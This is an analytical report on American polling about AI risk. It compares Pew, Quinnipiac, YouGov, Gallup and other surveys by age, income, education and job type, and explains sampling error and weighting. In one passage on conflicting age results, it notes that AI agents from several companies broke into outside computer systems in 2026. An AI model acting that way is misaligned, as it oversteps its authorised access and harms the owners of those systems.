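# Who Worries About AI Risk, and Will the Worry Last?

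## What would make concern about AI a durable coalition?

Surveys are the main record of how the public feels about artificial intelligence, and in the United States they show widespread worry. Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has asked American adults six times, in nearly the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% by the summer of 2023. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that it was 52% again in June 2026, when 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

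Almost the whole rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full run of readings as 37, 38, 52, 51, 50 and 52. The latest reading has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements since 2023 look like no change. Pew reworded the question after 2021 (the older version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what these do). But the December 2022 survey already used the new wording and came out only one point higher than the 2021 survey, so the rewording can't explain the jump.

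A durable coalition is a set of identifiable groups that share a concern, keep it over time and act on it together. Even if half the country gives pollsters the same answer, that alone doesn't make them a coalition. People who share a worry may have nothing else in common. They may drop it when the news changes, want opposite things done about it, or do nothing. Each part of the definition can fail on its own, so each is a separate test.

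### Three tests

A durable coalition needs concern about AI to be concentrated in identifiable groups. A party, union or church can organise worried people only if it can find them, and it finds them by the traits that go with the opinion, such as where they live, what work they do and how old they are. Pollsters look for these traits in crosstabs, which are tables that split a survey's answers by group. The crosstabs in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, show 44% of women and 32% of men "very concerned" about AI, a gap an organiser could use. Other splits look much flatter. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". If that is right, many people in the United States are worried about AI, but they don't form a bloc. A worry shared across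 all groups has few natural opponents, but it gives organisers no obvious group to start with.

The concern also has to last through events and across generations. Three years of steady readings is a short record, and Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The steadiness may also be partly due to Pew's question. Gallup (2026), which runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, saw attitudes to AI improve for two years and then cool in 2026. A steady total can also hide changes in who is worried, and a coalition whose members change every few years is not durable even if its size stays the same. In Pew's surveys, under-30s were the least worried age group in 2021 but have since caught up with most older groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could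 end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed.

Finally, people concerned about AI have to want similar things, and want them enough to act. They agree on broad aims. About eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many think so about protecting workers, according to a poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about environmental harm. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on the pace of development in September, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred slowing down.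 CBS News found that most people want AI to slow down and also want the United States to develop it faster than China does. It would be hard to do both without a deal that slows China as well.

People can also want something without giving it priority over other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument*, an American magazine, ran in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% were in both groups, because 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue.

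Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, does not think this means the issue is dead. He compares it with abortion: polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. On this view, a dormant worry can become a priority within weeks of an event that people can see in their own lives. That is a fair reason not to treat the 6% as a ceiling. But the comparison somewhat overstates AI's potential as a political issue, because campaigners on both sides of abortion had been organising for decades before the ruling and could use the anger at once.

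### How pollsters find people

Most American polling figures on AI come from a handful of pollsters, who find their respondents in very different ways. Pew's American Trends Panel is a standing group of adults who answer its surveys repeatedly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), Pew picks addresses at random from the Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails each a letter with some money in it, and invites the adult in the household with the next birthday. Because Pew selects people at random and nobody can volunteer, the panel is a probability sample, which means its sampling error can be calculated.

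Many people can decline to be surveyed, though. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 panelists Pew selected took the survey, or 86%. But only 12% of people had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

Pollsters correct for over- and under-represented groups by weighting, which means counting some answers for more than one person and others for less. If graduates make up half of a survey's respondents but 35% of adults, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate's as 1.3. Pew weights on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, how people voted in 2024 and how often they use the internet. Internet use probably matters for questions about AI, since people who avoid being online are unlikely to feel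 the same about AI as everyone else. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group between people who answer surveys and people who don't. If worried graduates answer more readily than relaxed ones, the graduate figure stays wrong however Pew weights it, and the published margin of error does not include that mistake.

Two other regular pollsters also use probability samples. Quinnipiac, a university in Connecticut, has live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. In March 2026 they reached 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran the poll on government priorities above and uses NORC's AmeriSpeak panel. Its weighting is simpler than Pew's. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists age, gender, census division, race, education and the 2024 vote, but not internet use.

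For its regular poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) draws respondents (1,559 adult citizens in one late-July survey) from an opt-in panel of volunteers who answer online surveys, then weights them to resemble the population. This is fast and cheap, and it works reasonably well for national totals on AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said this in a February survey. AP-NORC later got 64% for "too fast". The Economist poll found 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026), which is higher, but Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

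Opt-in polls can be misleading about young adults. Some volunteers click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward, and Pew's researchers suspect that they claim to be young or Hispanic to get past the screening questions. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a February 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the real share rounds to zero. It also describes a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies this as an Economist/YouGov poll. A month later, Pew asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question, and 3% of those under 30 agreed.

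This is less worrying than it sounds for estimates of the overall level of concern about AI. To turn a true 3% into 20%, about one in six young respondents would have to be insincere and agree with everything. If the same share of respondents to Pew's question about AI picked at random among the three answers, a true 50% would come out at around 47%. Fake respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most, and concern about AI is common. They can still obscure the gap between young and old, which anyone looking for a coalition needs to measure. Probability samples deserve much more trust for measuring age differences.

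Advocacy groups also run polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, had YouGov survey 1,001 voters in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise, so such polls are most useful when a neutral pollster has asked something similar. The institute found 62% concerned and 21% excited. Pew asked a similar question about two weeks later and found 52% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned, and 36% in the middle. The two results are compatible if some people who would fall in Pew's middle group leaned one way or the other in the institute's poll.

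The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults by text message and online panel in autumn 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. That is the textbook figure for a purely random sample with no weighting, but the pollster weighted the data, so the real margin is wider.

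### What the question does to the answer

Differences in sampling move a national figure by a few points. Differences in wording can move it by forty. On existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked people to rate the risk of extinction. On the balance of good and harm, Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from a technology-policy think tank, has voters almost evenly split. Set beside the other polls, the answers look like this:

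| Poll | What it asked about | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | How concerned people are about AI | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | AI in daily life: concerned, excited or both equally | 52% more concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 55% more harm |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Whether AI will be helpful or harmful | 39% more harmful |
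| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% high risk |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |

These findings don't contradict each other. Quinnipiac asked about excitement in a separate question, and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited. Pew's question makes such people choose which feeling is stronger or say the two are equal. Similarly, someone who thinks a threat to human survival has a one-in-fifty chance of happening can be "somewhat concerned" about it without calling it likely. But the claim that "Americans fear extinction from AI" can be supported with either 73% or 27%, depending on the question, and the groups counted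 as worried may differ as much as the totals do.

### How far to trust a subgroup

Crosstabs carry the evidence on who is worried, and they rest on far fewer people than the headline figure. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania poll from the summer of 2026, just 213 of the 1,320 respondents were aged 18 to 29. Now take a typical result: 44% of 215 young adults say they are worried. The usual 95% margin of error is

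1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share and n the number of people. With p = 0.44 and n = 215 this gives 0.066, or about 7 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 51%, which is the difference between a clear minority and a bare majority.

Weighting widens the margin of error further, because a sample provides less information when some answers count more than others. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. Without it, the margin for Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults would be 2.6 points. The published margin, which includes it, is 3.3, about a quarter wider. If weighting widens the margin for young adults by a similar proportion, it rises from 7 points to about 8. Pew's larger sample gives margins under 3 points for men, women and each party's supporters, but Pew provides margins for age groups only on request.

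Comparing two subgroups is even less reliable, since both figures can be off. Between the 213 youngest and the 289 oldest people in the Annenberg poll, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 9 points before weighting. A newspaper could easily report a smaller gap as a generational divide. Repeated polls reduce this problem, and by the same arithmetic, five separate polls that each show a six-point gap are better evidence than one poll that shows a ten-point gap.

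## Which age groups worry most about AI?

From 2021 to 2024, Americans over 50 were clearly more worried about AI than Americans under 30. By the summer of 2026 the youngest adults had caught up with the oldest, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least worried. These findings come from Pew Research Center's series on AI in daily life. For each age group, the table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited, followed in brackets by the percentage who felt more excited than concerned.

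| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 (25) | 34 (21) | 41 (13) | 43 (11) |
| 2022 | 29 (19) | 34 (18) | 43 (14) | 45 (10) |
| 2023 | 42 (17) | 48 (13) | 59 (7) | 61 (4) |
| 2024 | 39 (19) | 47 (14) | 56 (7) | 59 (4) |
| 2025 | 47 (14) | 48 (15) | 52 (7) | 56 (4) |
| 2026 | 55 (11) | 51 (12) | 47 (8) | 59 (4) |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose in every age group, but it rose by 11 points among under-30s and 18 among people over 50, so the gap between the youngest and the oldest widened. Since 2023, concern has risen another 13 points among under-30s and fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%, while the other two groups have barely changed. The rise and the fall roughly cancel out, which is why Pew's national figure was 52% in both 2023 and the latest survey.

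Since 2023, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who feel more concerned than excited about AI has fallen, but the share who feel more excited than concerned has risen only from 7% to 8%. Most of the shift was toward feeling both equally or not answering, a combined share that grew from 34% to 45%. After 2024, under-30s moved the other way, from this middle group to feeling more concerned than excited.

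If 500 of the 3,488 people in Pew's June 2026 survey were under 30, chance alone could move their figure by 4 or 5 points, and somewhat more after weighting. Their 16-point rise in two years is far too big to be chance, and in that time new adults replacing those who turned 30 could explain at most part of it. The remaining 4-point gap between under-30s and over-65s could be chance, and Pew treats the two groups as level. Young adults have therefore caught up with over-65s, but Pew's figures don't show that they worry more.

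Other pollsters found the same shift using different questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023, ten points below the national figure, to 47% in 2026, eight points above it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in the two years to December 2025, and 13 points among those under 30. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, the share of under-30s expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 53% in late winter to 47% in early summer, but each survey included only about 220 of them, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

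### Where the polls disagree

Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026 divides people by generation. Its youngest group, Gen Z, covers adults born from 1997 to 2008, nearly the same people as Pew's 18 to 29s. Quinnipiac University Poll gives these percentages:

| Generation (born) | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect fewer jobs | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time |
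|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 35 | 78 | 35 | 81 | 26 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39 | 81 | 41 | 71 | 25 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 36 | 79 | 36 | 67 | 21 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 39 | 82 | 34 | 66 | 15 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31 | 72 | 20 | 57 | 6 |

The generations barely differ in strong concern about AI, partly because eight in ten people call themselves concerned, which leaves groups little room to differ. They differ much more on jobs, with 81% of Gen Z and 57% of the Silent Generation expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Members of the Silent Generation were all at least 80, and a sample of 1,397 adults is unlikely to include many of them, so the Boomers' 66% is a more reliable figure for older people. It is still 15 points below Gen Z's.

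Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, pollsters for NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings towards a list of people and things, from very positive to very negative. Newsmax reports that 26% felt positive about AI and 46% negative, a net rating of minus 20. The net rating was minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34, minus 41 among women aged 18 to 49, and plus 2 among men over 50.

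A net rating exaggerates differences, because a person who switches from positive to negative counts twice. It is also less precise than a simple percentage. Voters under 35 made up a quarter of NBC's sample, about 250 people, so their net rating has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points before weighting. The 46-point gap between voters under 35 and men over 50 is still far too large to be chance, but it partly reflects gender as well as age. If the men and women in the sample were of similar ages, men under 50 and women over 50 together must average about minus 21, almost exactly the national figure. NBC's most extreme ratings come from groups whose age and gender both push opinion in the same direction.

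Views also differ among young adults. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), from a group that campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. In January 2026, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, while 57% of those aged 25 to 34 chose the benefits and 37% the risks. These results are hard to reconcile with NBC's minus 44 for everyone aged 18 to 34. Subgroups this narrow are small, and the split would need to appear in another poll or two to be convincing. Quinnipiac offers slight support, since Millennials, the youngest of whom were about 30, were the generation most likely to be "very excited" about AI (12%, against 4% of Gen Z).

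The polls disagree most clearly on whether AI is developing too fast. In May 2026, YouGov found that 79% of over-65s thought it was, against 64% of under-30s. AP-NORC found the opposite age pattern in late September, with 70% of under-30s and 60% of people aged 60 and over saying so (Pointer 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults found little difference by age, with between 61% and 65% of each age group saying "too quickly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

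The YouGov and Pew results may differ because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which older people tend to choose more often, while YouGov's three answers add up to 100% without one. In the same Pew survey, 21% of over-65s were unsure how AI would affect society, against 8% of under-30s. If the same shares were unsure about AI's pace, excluding them would raise Pew's figure from 63% in both groups to about 80% of over-65s and 68% of under-30s, close to what YouGov found.

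That doesn't work for AP-NORC, whose answers also leave no room for a large "not sure" group. Events may account for some of the difference. Between May and September several companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and young people's concern was already climbing, so a rise from 64% to 70% among under-30s is believable. But a fall from 79% to 60% among older people is hard to believe after those break-ins. AP-NORC's older group starts at 60, so it includes people in their early sixties, part of an age band in which Pew saw concern fall, but they are too few to explain a 19-point drop. The rest is probably sampling error, since AP-NORC's 10-point gap between young and old is about what chance can produce in groups of two or three hundred people. Pew's sample is the largest of the three, so its flat result is the best single estimate.

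Two Fox News polls taken within a month of each other show that the wording of a question can change which age group appears more worried about AI. In December 2025, pollsters asked voters to choose between careful development, to manage the risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development. In the January 2026 poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, pollsters asked instead whether the use of AI was moving too fast, and voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say yes. The mention of China probably drew some older voters towards rapid development, since conservatives also leaned that way in December.

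In YouGov's May poll, 33% of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, more than in any other age group. In a poll YouGov ran for CBS News (2026) that month, younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Pollsters who draw their samples at random find the reverse. Under-30s were the least likely age group to expect good from AI in both Pew's February survey, where 14% thought it would be positive for society, and Annenberg's summer survey, where 11% thought it would be positive for the country.

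Insincere respondents, a known problem in opt-in polls, can explain only part of this. About 3% of YouGov's under-30s said AI was moving too slowly. Someone picking at random among the three answers would choose that one a third of the time, so at most about one in ten under-30s could have answered at random, which would shift the "too fast" figure by only about 3 points. Young people who sign up for paid online surveys may also be more at ease with technology than others their age, which is one more reason to prefer the random samples here.

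### Why young adults turned

A survey can test an explanation for the change in young people's views if it asked all ages the same question, and the test is much better if it asked both before and after the change. Pew did that for two possible causes, the expectation that AI will cut jobs and the use of chatbots. The table shows both alongside the change in concern.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Use chatbots, 2024 to 2026 |
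|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39 to 55 (+16) | 61 to 73 (+12) | 55 to 66 (+11) |
| 30–49 | 47 to 51 (+4) | 66 to 74 (+8) | 41 to 61 (+20) |
| 50–64 | 56 to 47 (−9) | 69 to 72 (+3) | 25 to 42 (+17) |
| 65 and over | 59 to 59 (0) | 58 to 63 (+5) | 12 to 23 (+11) |

**Jobs.** The most popular explanation for young people's worry is that AI threatens the entry-level work they depend on. According to Newsmax, the Republican pollster Micah Roberts read NBC's figures roughly this way, saying that worries about jobs were especially relevant to younger voters and to women under 50. Pew's data fit this explanation, since the four age groups rank in the same order on how much their concern grew and how much their expectation of job losses grew. With only four groups, a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24, so this evidence is only suggestive. Gallup's separate series supports the timing, with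 the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce jobs rising from 62% to 75% in the year to 2026.

People's worries about their own work fit the job explanation less well. When Annenberg asked in late winter about losing a job or some hours to AI, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried, the highest share of any age group, against 29% of under-30s. Among people who were working, the figures were 48% and 33%. But the question hardly covers the entry-level problem, because it is about losing a job rather than finding one. YouGov asked more broadly about jobs that people and their families rely on, and 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried, against 51% of all adults. A proper test would compare young people looking for a first job with others of the same age already settled in one. Until a pollster does that, the evidence for the job explanation is circumstantial, though stronger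 than the evidence for the other explanations.

The table gives little support to some observers' view that young people are gloomy about AI because they use it heavily and learn not to trust it. Chatbot use grew most among people aged 30 to 64, whose concern rose slightly or fell. (Pew changed its question on use between the two surveys, but the change applied to all ages.) In February 2026, people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots about as much as under-30s did, and 34% of them used one every day, compared with 31% of under-30s. Yet 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49.

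People who use AI also tend to worry less about it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, against 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Familiarity might partly explain why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, many of whom first tried a chatbot in these two years, though people who were already calm about AI may also have been more willing to try it. Knowledge is different from use, however. In Quinnipiac's results, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

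The part of the idea about trust conflicts with Quinnipiac's finding that Gen Z trusts AI's information more than Boomers do. But young people have lost trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's polling, the share of under-30s with at least some trust fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell only from 31% to 27%. The timing matches the rise in concern. Annenberg has the data to settle whether young heavy users are gloomier than young people who avoid AI, but its published tables can't show this because they split people by age or by how much they use AI, never by both.

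**Creativity and relationships.** Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 53% of Americans thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 50% their ability to form meaningful relationships, while 16% and 5% expected improvement. Pew names these among the views on which adults under 30 stand out. Gottfried and colleagues report that 20% of under-30s say chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 2% of over-65s. Much of that gap exists because few older people use chatbots, but among users alone the figures are still about 30% and 9%.

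The evidence on relationships is weaker. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 7% of adults said chatbots hurt their own relationships and 6% said they helped, with little variation by age. Young people seem to fear for other people's friendships more than for their own. In Annenberg's figures, the age divide on fears of this kind falls at about 50 rather than 30. There, 53% of under-30s and 50% of those aged 30 to 49 expected AI to harm the creative arts, against 38% and 32% of the two older groups, and people aged 30 to 49 were slightly more pessimistic than under-30s about mental health. Pollsters have no comparable readings from before young people's concern rose, so nobody can say whether these fears grew with it or were already there.

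Young people's worry about AI may not come from one particular fear. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, from medical research to the accuracy of news, and under-30s were the most negative age group, or tied for most negative, in 11 of them. The widest gap between the youngest and the oldest was 32 points, over the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of over-65s expected harm. The gap on jobs was 19 points. People who have come to dislike AI in general will tend to expect harm from it in every area, so their fear for jobs may be as much a result of that dislike as a cause. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both of its 2026 surveys, which is the right design for separating cause from result, but it asked each jobs question in only one of the surveys. Asking the same young people those questions every few months would show whether the fear for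 jobs comes first.

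## Do education and income divide people over AI?

Americans with different incomes and levels of education worry about AI to much the same degree, but they differ on whether it will do them good. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 39% of adults with a four-year college degree and 38% of those without one were "very concerned" about AI. By household income, the figure was 40% below $50,000, 39% both from $50,000 to $100,000 and from $100,000 to $200,000, and 31% above $200,000. When people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, the figures rise to 86% for graduates and 77% for non-graduates. Graduates and non-graduates have been moving towards opposing parties (the education realignment), but strong concern about AI is not divided by education in the same way.

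In the same interviews, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives. It had asked a different sample the same question in April 2025. The table gives both sets of answers, in percentages.

| Group | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 | No opinion, 2025 | No opinion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59 | 60 | 26 | 26 | 16 | 14 |
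| $50,000–100,000 | 46 | 55 | 36 | 38 | 19 | 7 |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37 | 55 | 49 | 37 | 14 | 8 |
| Over $200,000 | 30 | 41 | 60 | 52 | 10 | 7 |
| Degree | 36 | 51 | 48 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| No degree | 48 | 58 | 32 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| All adults | 44 | 55 | 38 | 34 | 18 | 11 |

In 2025, the share of people who expected harm from AI fell steadily as household income rose. People in the poorest households were about twice as likely to expect harm as those in the richest. By 2026, the share had not changed among the poorest but had risen in every higher income band. The $100,000 to $200,000 band went from 22 points below the poorest to 5 points below. That year, the three lower bands were close together, and only the richest households were clearly less likely to expect harm.

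The middle income bands shifted in two different ways. In the $50,000 to $100,000 band, the share with no opinion fell by 12 points and the share expecting harm rose by 9, while the share expecting good hardly changed. It seems that people who had been undecided came to expect harm. In the band above, the share expecting good fell by 12 points, which means many people there must have given up a favourable view.

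Worry rose more among graduates than non-graduates, by 15 points against 10, which narrowed the gap between them from 12 points to 7. But non-graduates are about two-thirds of adults, so their smaller increase still accounts for a little over half of the national rise. Since worry barely changed in the poorest households, the non-graduates who became worried presumably had mostly middle or higher incomes. Almost all of the rise came from households with incomes above $50,000, and graduates contributed somewhat more than their share of the population.

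If each of the two middle income bands held about 350 people, chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 points between the two years, allowing for weighting. The 18-point rise is well above that, and the 9-point rise is borderline. The richest band is smaller, perhaps 150 people, so its 11-point rise could be chance. The overall increase seems to have stopped. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found 53% of adults expecting more harm, little different from March.

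People can be equally concerned about AI and still disagree about whether it will do them more harm than good, because the two questions cover different things. When asked how concerned they are, people can count every risk they have heard of, to anyone. When asked about harm, they have to weigh good against bad in their own lives. In households above $200,000, 76% were at least somewhat concerned and 52% expected more good than harm. Those shares add up to 128%, so at least 28% of this group must have held both views. In households under $50,000, only 26% expected more good than harm, so at most 26% can have held both.

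### What other pollsters find

Pew Research Center asked a related question in February 2026, about AI's effect over the next 20 years on respondents personally. Its sample is much larger than Quinnipiac's, and it offered people a middle answer. Pew sorts families into three income tiers after adjusting their earnings, and the percentages are:

| Family income | Positive for them | Equally positive and negative | Negative for them | Not sure |
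|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 17 | 23 | 32 | 27 |
| Middle | 22 | 28 | 32 | 16 |
| Upper | 34 | 31 | 24 | 11 |

The lower and middle income tiers were equally likely to expect a bad effect, and the upper tier was less likely to, which is close to the pattern in Quinnipiac's 2026 figures. The share expecting a good effect still rose steadily with income. Lower-income people were also far more often unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 44% of the lower tier, 39% of the middle and 27% of the upper expected a bad effect, which partly restores the earlier pattern of pessimism falling as income rises.

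Pew also asked about AI's effect on society, and income divided people less on that question. The upper-income tier was 9 points more likely than the lower to expect a positive effect, compared with 17 points on the question about AI's effect on them personally.

Two Fox News polls found that voters with higher incomes were more positive about AI. In April 2026, 43% of all voters viewed AI favourably, compared with 54% of those in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Women without a college degree were among the least favourable groups, with 60% viewing it unfavourably, compared with 54% of all voters. In the earlier poll, the dividing line between more and less positive voters was an income of $50,000. If that line has since risen, it would fit Quinnipiac's finding that middle-income people have become more negative about AI, but Fox News may simply have reported a different cut-off.

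Pew's report does not split these answers by education. When Research!America asked people to choose between AI's benefits and its risks, graduates were more likely than non-graduates to choose the benefits. Between 2020 and 2026, the share choosing the risks grew in both groups. This supports the idea that graduates have become less positive, but not that they moved faster than everyone else. The main evidence for a faster shift among graduates is Quinnipiac's two polls.

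### Office workers and manual workers

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asks people with jobs whether their work is white-collar, blue-collar or something else. The percentages below come from its April 2025 and March 2026 surveys.

| | White-collar, 2025 | White-collar, 2026 | Blue-collar, 2025 | Blue-collar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm in daily life | 36 | 50 | 54 | 59 |
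| AI will do more good in daily life | 52 | 43 | 29 | 32 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 58 | 71 | 64 | 73 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about own job | 25 | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Use AI at work | 41 | 49 | 14 | 18 |

(The last row is only roughly comparable across the years. In 2025 it counts people who used AI at work "sometimes" or "very often", and in 2026 people who said they used it to help them do their job.)

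White-collar workers' expectation of harm also rose more, by 14 points against 5 for blue-collar workers, which halved the gap between the two groups. Only about 310 white-collar and 270 blue-collar workers took part in 2026, so the remaining 9-point gap is about as large as chance could produce.

Worry about one's own job follows the opposite pattern. White-collar workers were 10 points more likely than blue-collar workers to fear that AI would make their job obsolete, and 60% of blue-collar workers were "not concerned at all". But the two groups were equally likely to think AI would cut jobs in general.

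A likely reason is that people think physical work is safe from AI. *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, by the American polling firm Change Research, reports that voters across parties and age groups made this argument when they wrote about the future of work. One woman wrote, "AI will never turn a wrench." Blue-collar workers who expect harm from AI must mostly be thinking of something other than losing their own jobs, such as higher bills, worse services or trouble for their children, but Quinnipiac did not ask them what harm they expected.

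Neither white-collar nor blue-collar workers can account for the rise in job fears among workers as a whole. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that 24% of workers were worried about their own job in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. In 2026, white-collar workers were 39% of the employed and 32% of them were worried, while blue-collar workers were 34% of the employed and 22% of them were worried. Together they contribute about 20 of the 30 points (0.39 × 32 + 0.34 × 22). The other 10 points must come from the remaining 27% of workers, so about 37% of them were worried. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 17%. Rounding could shift either figure by several points, but it could not explain a rise of about 20 points.

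These are people who call their work neither white-collar nor blue-collar, or who would not say. They include 28% of employed non-graduates and 32% of employed women. Many probably work in shops, care homes, restaurants or call centres. Comparing only white-collar and blue-collar workers leaves out the people whose job fears seem to have grown fastest.

Gallup has a longer series on whether workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. When it began in 2017, graduates were clearly less worried than non-graduates, but the two groups are now nearly level. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers had this worry in August 2026, up 7 points in a year. The education figures appear in dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*, a news agency's summary of the same survey. Among graduates, the worry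 jumped from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools appeared, and reached 25% in 2026, compared with 29% among non-graduates.

### Which jobs are exposed, and who feels threatened

Economists try to measure how much of each job AI could do without asking workers how they feel. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, use one of the best-known measures, an index that Eloundou and colleagues built in 2024. It starts from a standard list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Human judges and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, decided for every task whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They sorted the tasks into three groups, according to whether the model could do this alone, only with additional software, or not at all. An occupation's exposure is then

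exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 is the share of tasks in the first group and E2 the share in the second. A job with 30% of its tasks in the first group and 40% in the second scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The workers in Bloom and Makridis's data, a Gallup panel, score about 0.45 on average. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of nearly a fifth.

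Earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine work in the middle of the pay scale. Language models can do more of the work in well-paid jobs that require a degree, because much of it is reading, writing and analysis. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, describes an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that ranked counties by how many of their workers do jobs AI could handle. Manhattan, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle's King County, where many people work in offices, are among the most exposed. The exposure scores date from GPT-4 and are probably too low, because models have become much more capable since, but office work should still rank above manual work.

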